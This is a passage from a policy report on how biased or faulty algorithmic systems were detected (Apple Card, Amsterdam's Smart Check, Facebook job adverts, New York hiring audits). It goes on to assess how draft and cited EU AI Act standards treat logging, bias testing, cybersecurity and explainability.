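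The bank already had a fair-lending programme to keep prohibited characteristics out of its model. US law required it to give reasons only when it refused credit, so these customers, who had received less credit than they expected, got no explanation. They also had no data about other customers. Unequal limits within two couples are a good reason to investigate, but they aren't enough to show how the bank treats women in general.

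For its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), the New York State Department of Financial Services reviewed thousands of pages of records, interviewed complainants and analysed data on nearly 400,000 applicants from New York. It mainly used regression, which can estimate how outcomes differ between women and men whose other characteristics are the same. It found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and it found no evidence of deliberate discrimination or unlawful disparate impact.

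The regulator also asked the bank to explain its decision on each person who had complained to the regulator. The bank could do so in every case, citing factors such as credit score, debt and missed payments. Couples who shared their finances often had different credit records, for example because only one of them was named on the mortgage. These explanations answered the individual complaints, and the bank could have avoided much of the suspicion by giving them earlier. Only the statistical analysis could support a conclusion about the other applicants.

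What the analysis can show depends on which characteristics it held constant. The hypothetical bank described earlier refused more creditworthy women than creditworthy men because of short credit histories. If an analyst compares only women and men with equally long histories, the gap disappears. This shows that the bank treats applicants with similar files alike, but not whether credit history is a fair criterion. The regulator acknowledges that ordinary credit data often reflect past discrimination, and says that lenders may lawfully use them. It published no figures from the regression, no full list of the characteristics it held constant and no account of how it established applicants' sex, so outsiders cannot check its conclusion.

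The changes were mostly to how customers were treated. The bank dropped a rule that made customers wait six months to appeal against their credit limit, and Apple began to explain on its website which data affect the terms. Refused applicants could join a new programme to learn how to qualify. By March 2021, more than 70,000 people had enrolled and nearly 5,000 of them had been approved for a card.

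### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried harder than most public bodies to build a fair system. Its Smart Check model selected welfare applications for closer investigation. Investigators can request bank statements and visit applicants' homes, so being wrongly selected can be distressing even for applicants who eventually get the money.

Amsterdam's welfare fraud model was an explainable boosting machine, an interpretable model that adds up a separate contribution from each input. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the model had 15 inputs and used no protected characteristics such as sex or ethnic origin. The city also assessed the effects on privacy and human rights. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the consulting firm Deloitte and the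 city's data protection officer approved the project. A council that included welfare recipients opposed it, arguing that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and that the system was disproportionate to the problem.

In 2022 the city ran the model on about a year of recent applications. Investigators re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. But when the city tested its caseworkers in the same way, they more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

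The city then reweighted the training examples, giving more weight to Western applicants whose files had needed investigation and non-Western applicants whose files had not, and less weight to the other two groups. The gap by nationality almost disappeared. The city had not tested for differences between applicants with and without children, and Lighthouse Reports later found that the reweighting had increased the disadvantage for parents.

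In 2023 the city ran a live pilot on nearly 1,600 applications. The corrected model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than others, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also sent more people to investigators than the caseworkers had, and was hardly better at choosing whom to investigate. The city stopped the project in November 2023. It estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

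Some of this was predictable from the city's records. More than half of the training examples were cases that had needed investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. A model trained on such data will tend to flag too many people unless the developer raises the threshold. But nothing in the documentation or the model's readable structure seems to have shown that the bias would reverse, and why it did is still unclear.

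The reversal by sex may partly be due to chance. If the pilot had included 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, the gap of 2.2 percentage points would be smaller than its margin of error, about three points. With higher error rates, the same relative difference would be stronger evidence of a real disparity. The city's project manager said that the team could not "definitely" rule out discrimination, and a pilot of this size could hardly have done so.

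The journalists who reported the case had unusually good access. The city gave them the code and several versions of the model after a public records request. It could not legally share applicants' data, so Lighthouse Reports designed tests, and the city ran them and returned totals for each group. The journalists had to trust those totals, though they saw no sign that anyone had altered them. Although the project was carefully documented, the city could not recreate its split between training and test data, and some results for the corrected model differed from those in the city's earlier bias report.

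The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry for Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, lists the model as out of use. It still states that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. The city found this before the pilot, and someone who read only the register would not learn that the pilot contradicted it.

In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* (2026), the researcher Hilde Weerts says that people can only really establish discrimination after it has happened. The 2022 test is a partial exception, because it revealed the first bias on real applications without subjecting anyone to an investigation. Repeating it with the corrected model on new applications might have revealed the reversed bias in the same way. Amsterdam has gone back to relying on its caseworkers, even though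 its own analysis found them biased against women and Dutch nationals.

### Who saw Facebook's job adverts

Employers who advertise on Facebook choose a broad audience, and Facebook's algorithm decides which people in that audience see the advert. The campaign group Global Witness bought adverts for real jobs in several countries without selecting an audience by sex. It then checked the figures Facebook gives advertisers on who saw each advert. Napolitano reports that in France women made up 93% of the people who saw an advert for preschool teachers and 6% of those who saw one for mechanics.

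An advert could be shown mostly to women because more women than men were online, but this makes it much harder to explain opposite results from two adverts with the same audience settings. The test doesn't show whether the algorithm responded to the advert's content, to users' clicks or to their past behaviour. In earlier experiments, however, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) used images that were almost transparent, so that software could see them but people couldn't. The proportion of men and women shown each advert still depended on the image, so users' reactions to the pictures could not have been the cause.

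Meta, Facebook's owner, argued to the French regulator that its algorithm merely finds the people most interested in an advert, much as a sports brand advertises in a sports magazine. But explaining the algorithm's purpose does not remove the unequal outcome, and past interest in a job may itself reflect stereotypes. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) tested whether qualifications could explain the difference. They advertised delivery jobs that required much the same skills at Domino's, whose drivers are mostly men, and at Instacart, whose workers are mostly women. Facebook showed the Domino's advert to relatively more men. LinkedIn showed no such difference.

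On 18 February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta had indirectly discriminated by sex (MediaLaws, *Impact of Meta’s policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*). According to the Dutch law firm Prakken d'Oliveira, tests by Global Witness established a presumption of discrimination. Meta then had to rebut it and, KVIA reports, failed to show that its algorithm did not discriminate. The claimants did not need to see inside the algorithm. France's Défenseur des droits, a public rights watchdog, reached the same conclusion on 10 October 2025 and gave Meta three months to report on measures to prevent discrimination. According to NDTV, Meta said it disagreed and was assessing its options. Neither body can fine a company, so claimants may still have to go to court.

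This kind of test is cheap because anyone can buy an advert, but it is limited to what the platform reports. Facebook gives advertisers figures by age and sex but not by ethnic origin, so testing for ethnic discrimination takes more elaborate methods. Applicants can't test an employer's private screening software this way.

### Compulsory audits in New York City

New York City tried to make such testing routine. Since July 2023, employers there may use certain automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotion only if an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary showing what share of each sex, each ethnic group and each combination of the two was selected or scored above the median. It must also publish the ratio of each group's share to the highest group's share. The law sets no minimum ratio, and the audit does not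 have to cover age or disability.

Few employers have published audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give to candidates. The researchers could not establish whether the other 373 employers, for which no audit report was found, had broken the law. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does so. An employer with no published audit may have no such tool, may have decided that its tool is exempt, or may be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for this situation.

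An employer also has a reason to interpret the law narrowly. A published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant bring a discrimination claim, while an employer that considers its tool exempt publishes nothing. The published audits may therefore come disproportionately from employers with good results.

*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 16 people who work in algorithm auditing. The interviewees said they had trouble getting data from employers and software companies, and they disagreed about who should count as an independent auditor. The law assumes that auditors can obtain the records they need, but they depend on their clients for access.

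Official enforcement has found little more. New York's State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city department responsible for the law had received only two complaints. The department had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. Most of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline also failed to reach the department. The low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that the tools are fair, particularly since rejected applicants often don't know that an employer used one.

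The law has still led employers to publish selection rates that they probably would not have published otherwise, and these audits can reveal a large disparity. But each employer decides whether the law applies to it, and the public can see only the audits that employers choose to post.

### Which evidence was decisive

The table compares the five systems. It omits the New York law because the law covers many tools, and the studies of compliance did not test the tools themselves.

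| System | Evidence that exposed the fault or cleared the system | What explanations and records added | Who had access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care-management score | Scores compared with patients' health | The training target revealed the cause | Researchers working with a hospital |
| Epic sepsis model | Alerts compared with sepsis cases | The inputs suggested a cause | Researchers at customers' hospitals |
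| Apple Card | Credit decisions for women and men with similar credit records | Explanations answered individual complaints | A regulator with legal powers |
| Smart Check | Flagged applications that investigators rechecked | Code and documents helped journalists to trace the model's history | The city, and journalists through the city |
| Facebook job adverts | Share of women and men who saw each advert | Little | Anyone who could buy adverts |

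Outcome data were decisive in all five cases. None of the faults was first found through an explanation of an individual output. Records were more useful than explanations for finding causes, especially for the care-management score. In the Tempe crash, by contrast, investigators found the fault in the car's logs, but they had a single event to explain. The faults in the five cases were patterns across thousands of people, which nobody could have seen in one person's record.

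The tests also needed different data. Testers of the health score, the sepsis model and Smart Check had to know the truth about each case, such as whether a patient had sepsis. For Facebook, it was enough to count who saw each advert.

Most of the data came from organisations that used the systems. Hospitals could link scores to patients' later health, and Amsterdam could link its model's choices to investigators' findings. A provider that sells a finished model may never see such data, but the AI Act places most testing duties on providers. A provider could test a hiring tool carefully and still miss a fault that only its customers' records would reveal.

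Explanations may find faults more often than the five well-known cases suggest, because researchers and journalists tend to publish statistical findings about systems in use. If explanations lead developers to drop or repair faulty models before release, as Cinà and colleagues suspect, the public will probably never hear about it.

### Faults that nobody looked for

The known cases also provide little evidence of how common faults are, because people find only the faults they look for. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare-fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, so the absence of reported bias before outsiders examined the model was not evidence that it was unbiased. France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

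Suppose employers use 1,000 hiring systems, and outsiders test 50 of them after complaints and find faults in 30. If the 20 that passed have no faults, the total number of faulty systems could be anywhere from 30 to 980. The 60% rate among the tested systems can't be applied to the rest, because people complain about systems they already suspect. The 20 that passed don't represent the rest either, because each may have passed a test for one kind of bias and have another that nobody measured. Amsterdam, for example, tested for bias by nationality and sex but not by parenthood.

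Unequal access to systems also skews which faults are found. Journalists can test a platform that sells adverts to everyone, and university hospitals employ researchers who can check a medical model. Far fewer outsiders can examine the software that one employer uses to rank CVs. Napolitano points out that even the record of bias tests proposed in a draft European standard would be available only to providers and authorities, so finding discrimination would still depend on someone taking the initiative.

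Random checks would give a better estimate. If an authority chose 100 of the 1,000 systems at random, tested each in the same way and found faults in 20, the true rate would probably lie between about 12% and 28%. The authority would need a list of the systems and legal access to the deployers' data, and it would miss any fault that its tests did not cover. None of the faults in the five systems above was found through random checks.

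## What technical standards ask for

Providers are more likely to look for a fault if a standard requires them to. The EU relies on harmonised standards for details that the AI Act leaves open, such as how to measure accuracy or bias. These are European standards that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, and a provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the part of the Act that the standard covers.

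### From a duty to a checklist

The European Commission requests a standard, and CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations, write it. The Commission then reviews it and decides whether to cite it. If a provider follows a cited standard, the authorities have to prove that its system does not comply, as the Commission explains in its guide to AI standards. Providers may comply in another way, but then they have to show the authorities that their system complies.

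The duty to keep logs shows how a standard adds detail. Article 12 of the Act requires a system to record relevant events automatically. The first part of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft from May 2026, breaks this down into steps. The provider identifies the situations in which its system could cause harm and answers set questions about them, including whether the harm would be irreversible. If it would, the logs must last long enough for someone to identify the harm and trace its source. An assessor can check each step, and an annex matches the clauses to the articles of the Act.

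The provider still makes the judgements. If an applicant complains after the six-month minimum retention period, whether her record still exists could depend on how the provider answered the question about irreversible harm. A provider might answer that a missed interview is reversible because she can apply elsewhere.

The draft also defines traceability, which the Act does not. Under this definition, logs must allow an authority or the provider to verify that the system ran as the version sold and within its intended purpose. An investigator would need more than that in the earlier example of the warehouse applicant. The program that dropped a job from her CV was the version the provider had sold, and the employer used it for recruitment, as intended, so a log could meet the definition and show nothing wrong. Other clauses, on events that help people analyse hazards, may require more, but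 only if the provider has recognised the hazard.

Because the annex links clauses to particular articles, the presumption covers only those articles. Even perfect logs create no presumption that a system is accurate, so records cannot replace tests in this legal sense.

### One finished standard

So far the Commission has cited only one standard for the AI Act, EN 18286. It covers quality management, meaning the procedures a provider uses to design, test, document and monitor its systems. National standards bodies voted down the first draft, which drew 1,288 comments, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the published version in July, and the Commission cited it on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert.

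The table gives the position in late 2026. The prefix "pr" marks a draft.

| Subject | Document | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Cited in October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Draft, publication planned for May 2027 |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | Draft |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | Draft, comment period in Germany ended in October |
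| Accuracy | prEN 18229-4 | Project began in August 2026 |
| Robustness | prEN 18229-5 | Project began in August 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft, publication planned for January 2027 |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | Draft, opened for comment in October 2026 |
| Data quality | prEN 18284 | Draft |

The position of accuracy and robustness in this list has changed. In November 2025, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2025), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed both under prEN 18229-2. By July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) listed transparency under that number, and the framework had no part on accuracy or robustness. According to the *AI trustworthiness framework* entry for Part 4 from DIN, the German standards body, a separate project on accuracy began on 4 August. DIN gives the same date for Part 5, on robustness.

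The Spanish AI supervisor AESIA still refers providers to the old number, prEN 18229-2, in its interim guide to robustness, but that number now belongs to a draft on transparency. One DIN entry combines the old title, "Accuracy and robustness", with a description of the transparency draft.

The two standards that most directly concern whether a system works are therefore the furthest from completion. EN 18286 took about eight and a half months from the end of public comment to citation. At that pace, public comment on the accuracy and robustness standards would have to end by about March 2027 for the Commission to cite them before the high-risk duties begin that December. This may be possible, because the working group already had a text on both subjects in early 2026. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) reports that the two organisations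 also adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work.

### Thresholds, methods and processes

A standard can set a threshold, such as a maximum error rate. It can describe how to measure the error rate and let the provider choose the limit. Or it can prescribe a process, such as requiring someone to choose a limit, record it and approve the result. The table sorts the main documents on explanation, records and verification into these three types. Most come from ISO and IEC, the international standards organisations.

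| Document | Subject | What it sets |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Explainability | Methods: describes aims and approaches |
| ISO/IEC 12792 | Transparency | Part of a process: classifies the information to provide |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging | A process, with requirements for what the system can log |
| ISO/IEC 24029-1 | Robustness of neural networks | Background on existing methods |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Robustness, by proof | A method |
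| ISO/IEC 24029-3 | Robustness, by statistics | A method |
| ISO/IEC TS 12791 | Unwanted bias | Methods for reducing it |
| ISO/IEC 42119 series | Testing of AI | Methods and a process, partly unfinished |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | A process, with required tests and acceptance criteria |

None of these documents sets a minimum accuracy or a maximum gap between groups. For example, *AI Risk Management*, a European draft from CEN-CENELEC, requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify what level is acceptable.

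Explainability has the weakest support in the standards. It is not among the ten subjects on which the Commission requested standards, and the closest of these is transparency towards the people who use a system. TS 6254 is a technical specification, which has less authority than a full standard, and no European standard for the AI Act makes it compulsory. A provider could also follow TS 6254 without ever testing its explanations on a model with a planted fault. Logging has stronger support because the European draft on logging incorporates ISO/IEC 24970 by reference, so a provider that wants the presumption of conformity for its logs will have to follow both.

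For verification, the ISO/IEC 24029 series gives engineers a common way to assess robustness, so two providers' results can be compared. The second part covers formal methods, meaning mathematical proofs, and the third covers statistical methods. ISO/IEC's *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* recommends statistical methods as a supplement to other assessments because they explore a wide range of inputs. But a method for calculating the share of cases on which a model is provably right doesn't specify how large a share a regulator should require.

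CEN-CENELEC's draft *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* goes further than the rest, with separate clauses on testing for poisoned data, altered inputs and leaks of confidential data. For altered inputs, the provider must work out which attacks are relevant and what the attacker is likely to know, which makes it harder to get a good result by choosing a weak attack. The draft promises "objective criteria" for deciding whether a protection is adequate, but its clause on acceptance criteria takes up less than a page, so it can hardly contain limits for every kind of system and attack. Where a technique isn't reasonably attainable, the provider may use another and justify the choice in its documentation. The draft also states that it cannot guarantee protection against every attack.

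The cybersecurity draft defines "model flaws", a term in Article 15 that Nolte and colleagues found had no settled meaning. It defines a model flaw as a weakness in a model's design, architecture, configuration or implementation that someone exploits to compromise the system. A note adds that flaws exist independently of attacks, which leaves it unclear whether a weakness that nobody has yet exploited counts.

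### The draft standard on bias

The draft standard on bias, prEN 18283, addresses discrimination most directly. As Napolitano describes it, a provider must first identify the groups at risk, starting from the characteristics listed in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. The provider then records all later choices, including the measure for each risk and the tolerances fixed before testing, in a "bias profile" that becomes part of the technical documentation.

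The Charter is a useful starting point because its list is longer than the one most auditors use. It includes language, social origin and property as well as sex, ethnic origin, age and disability. A lender using this list would have a reason to test whether its model favours applications in good English, as Gemma 3 27B did in the experiments on unmentioned biases. Parenthood is not on the list, however, so Amsterdam could have covered every item and still missed that its welfare model disadvantaged parents.

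According to Napolitano, the draft also requires a provider to show through its tests that a system is acceptable. This is the reverse of common practice. Suppose a provider tests a hiring system on 300 qualified women and 300 qualified men, and it rejects 23% of the women and 17% of the men. The gap is 6 points, with a margin of error of 6.4. The difference is not significant in an ordinary test, so the provider reports that the system passed. But the true gap could be as large as 12.4 points. If the provider has to show that the gap is no more than 5 points, the system fails. It would fail even if it had rejected 20% of both groups, because the margin of error would still be more than 5 points.

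This is a clear improvement, since a provider can no longer pass by testing too few people. But it also gives providers a reason to choose a wide tolerance. If the system really does reject 20% of both groups, the number of people the provider needs for an 80% chance of passing depends on the tolerance:

| Tolerance | Qualified people needed in each group |
|---:|---:|
| 2 points | 8,400 |
| 5 points | 1,350 |
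| 11 points | 280 |

A provider with little data could set the tolerance at 11 points and pass. The draft requires the provider to set this figure in advance, but Napolitano mentions no upper limit. An authority that reads the bias profile would at least see the figure and could object.

The draft requires providers to test the data and the system's outputs, but only recommends testing real-world outcomes. One likely reason is that compulsory outcome tests would need the cooperation of deployers, who hold most of the records. Yet only real-world outcomes revealed the bias in the care-management score and the reversed bias in Amsterdam's corrected model.

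According to DIN's *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026), the draft covers bias that the provider and deployer do not want, judged by their own specification of the system. If an employer asked for a system that penalises career breaks, the draft, read literally, could leave out that penalty, even though it can be indirect discrimination whatever the employer intended.

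Equality bodies have asked whether standards will now decide when a system is too biased, and Equinet's *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias* (2025) has a section on the question. This draft standard wouldn't settle it, because the presumption of conformity applies to the AI Act and not to equality law. A court could still find discrimination in a system that stayed within the standard's tolerance. But an employer would surely cite the passed test in its defence, and a rejected applicant would need her own evidence to answer it.

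### The case for process standards

There are reasonable arguments for standards that set no thresholds. The same error rate can be excellent for predicting loan defaults and dangerous for detecting sepsis, so a single threshold for all high-risk systems would be too strict for some and too lax for others. Requirements on a company's processes can also cover problems that no test of a model would find. For example, Uber's supervisors rarely watched the videos of their test-car operators, and an audit of its procedures could have caught this. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that ANEC, which represents consumers in standardisation, supports EN 18286 because it turns legal requirements into processes that people can verify.

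Aviation has the longest experience with this approach. In large aircraft, a catastrophic failure must be expected less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this through testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or more than 300,000 years for a single aircraft. Regulators therefore judge conventional aircraft software largely by how rigorously its developers specified, reviewed and tested it, and demand more rigour where a failure would do more harm.

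Machine learning does not fit this scheme well, because nobody specifies line by line what a trained model should do. In 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) updated its guidance for systems that assist pilots and other staff or work alongside them. EASA asks for both learning assurance and explainability. Learning assurance is evidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, so that the model performs as required, works on new data and remains robust. For a camera system that finds the runway, the developer would have to show that the training images cover the weather, light and airports the aircraft will encounter. The developer would also have to recheck the model after installing it on the aircraft's computer, where it may behave slightly differently.

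EASA divides explainability according to who needs it. Engineers and accident investigators need to understand how the model behaves and what it did before an incident, which also requires recorded data. Pilots need information they can use when they make a decision, such as a warning that the camera's estimate is unreliable. Neither kind of explainability replaces learning assurance. EASA also accepts that developers may not always be able to explain the model well enough, in which case they need other protection against the remaining risk, such as an independent monitor or a backup system.

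The AI Act has similar elements, but some differences weaken the comparison. EASA examines the evidence before it approves an aircraft, whereas most providers under Annex III assess themselves. Aviation has also long had its own legislation, which the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended together with the AI Act. It also has a long tradition of investigating every serious accident, whereas the rejection of a job applicant leaves no physical evidence to investigate.

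The main argument for process evidence is also weaker in hiring and lending. Aviation relies on process evidence because catastrophic failures are too rare to measure, but a provider can measure a gap of five percentage points between women and men with a few thousand people. For this kind of discrimination, a process standard is most useful if it requires providers to measure the gap. It is least useful if a certificate for good procedures replaces that measurement, which is a risk while EN 18286 is the only standard the Commission has cited.

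### Who writes the standards

CEN and CENELEC draft the AI standards in a joint committee, JTC 21. Its members come from industry, civil society and universities, and join through their national standards bodies. In July 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, arguing that a few large companies dominate the work. It also wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes and working documents.

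The complaint draws on two judgments of the EU Court of Justice. In 2016 the Court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and in 2024 it ruled that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing finished standards. The Court has not decided whether this extends to drafts and minutes, as the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* notes. Access to drafts can also cost money, as DIN charges at least €105.20 for the draft on human oversight.

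The European Commission told the Ombudsman that standard-setting is a private activity based on consensus. Seven of its officials observe the committee without taking part in the drafting, and in February 2025 about a dozen reviewed all the drafts. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard, and governments or the European Parliament can object to one it has cited. But the Commission had told the campaign group that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations, so the claim about large companies is hard to confirm or refute. The committee's 2025 survey received 146 replies from 195 eligible participants, but according to ETUC's newsletter, the replies may not be representative.

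The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026. The Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) finds no maladministration and accepts that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them. Anjinho still encouraged the Commission to use its existing means to make the standards bodies more open, and made a series of suggestions. The Ombudsman's announcement two days later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), presents this as a request, which the Commission doesn't have to follow.

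More openness would not settle the deeper objection, which is about what a technical committee should decide at all. *Standardised bias?*, an article in Internet Policy Review, discusses the limits of standardisation under the headings of feasibility, legitimacy and fundamental rights. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* noted that the standards bodies would have to make "broader discretionary choices" about protecting fundamental rights. The Commission says that it checks whether a standard fits the law but may not interfere with technical content. Setting a maximum gap between the rejection rates of women and men is partly a legal decision and partly a technical one. The bias draft leaves that decision to each provider rather than the committee. Providers have a commercial interest in the number and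 no duty to tell applicants what they chose.
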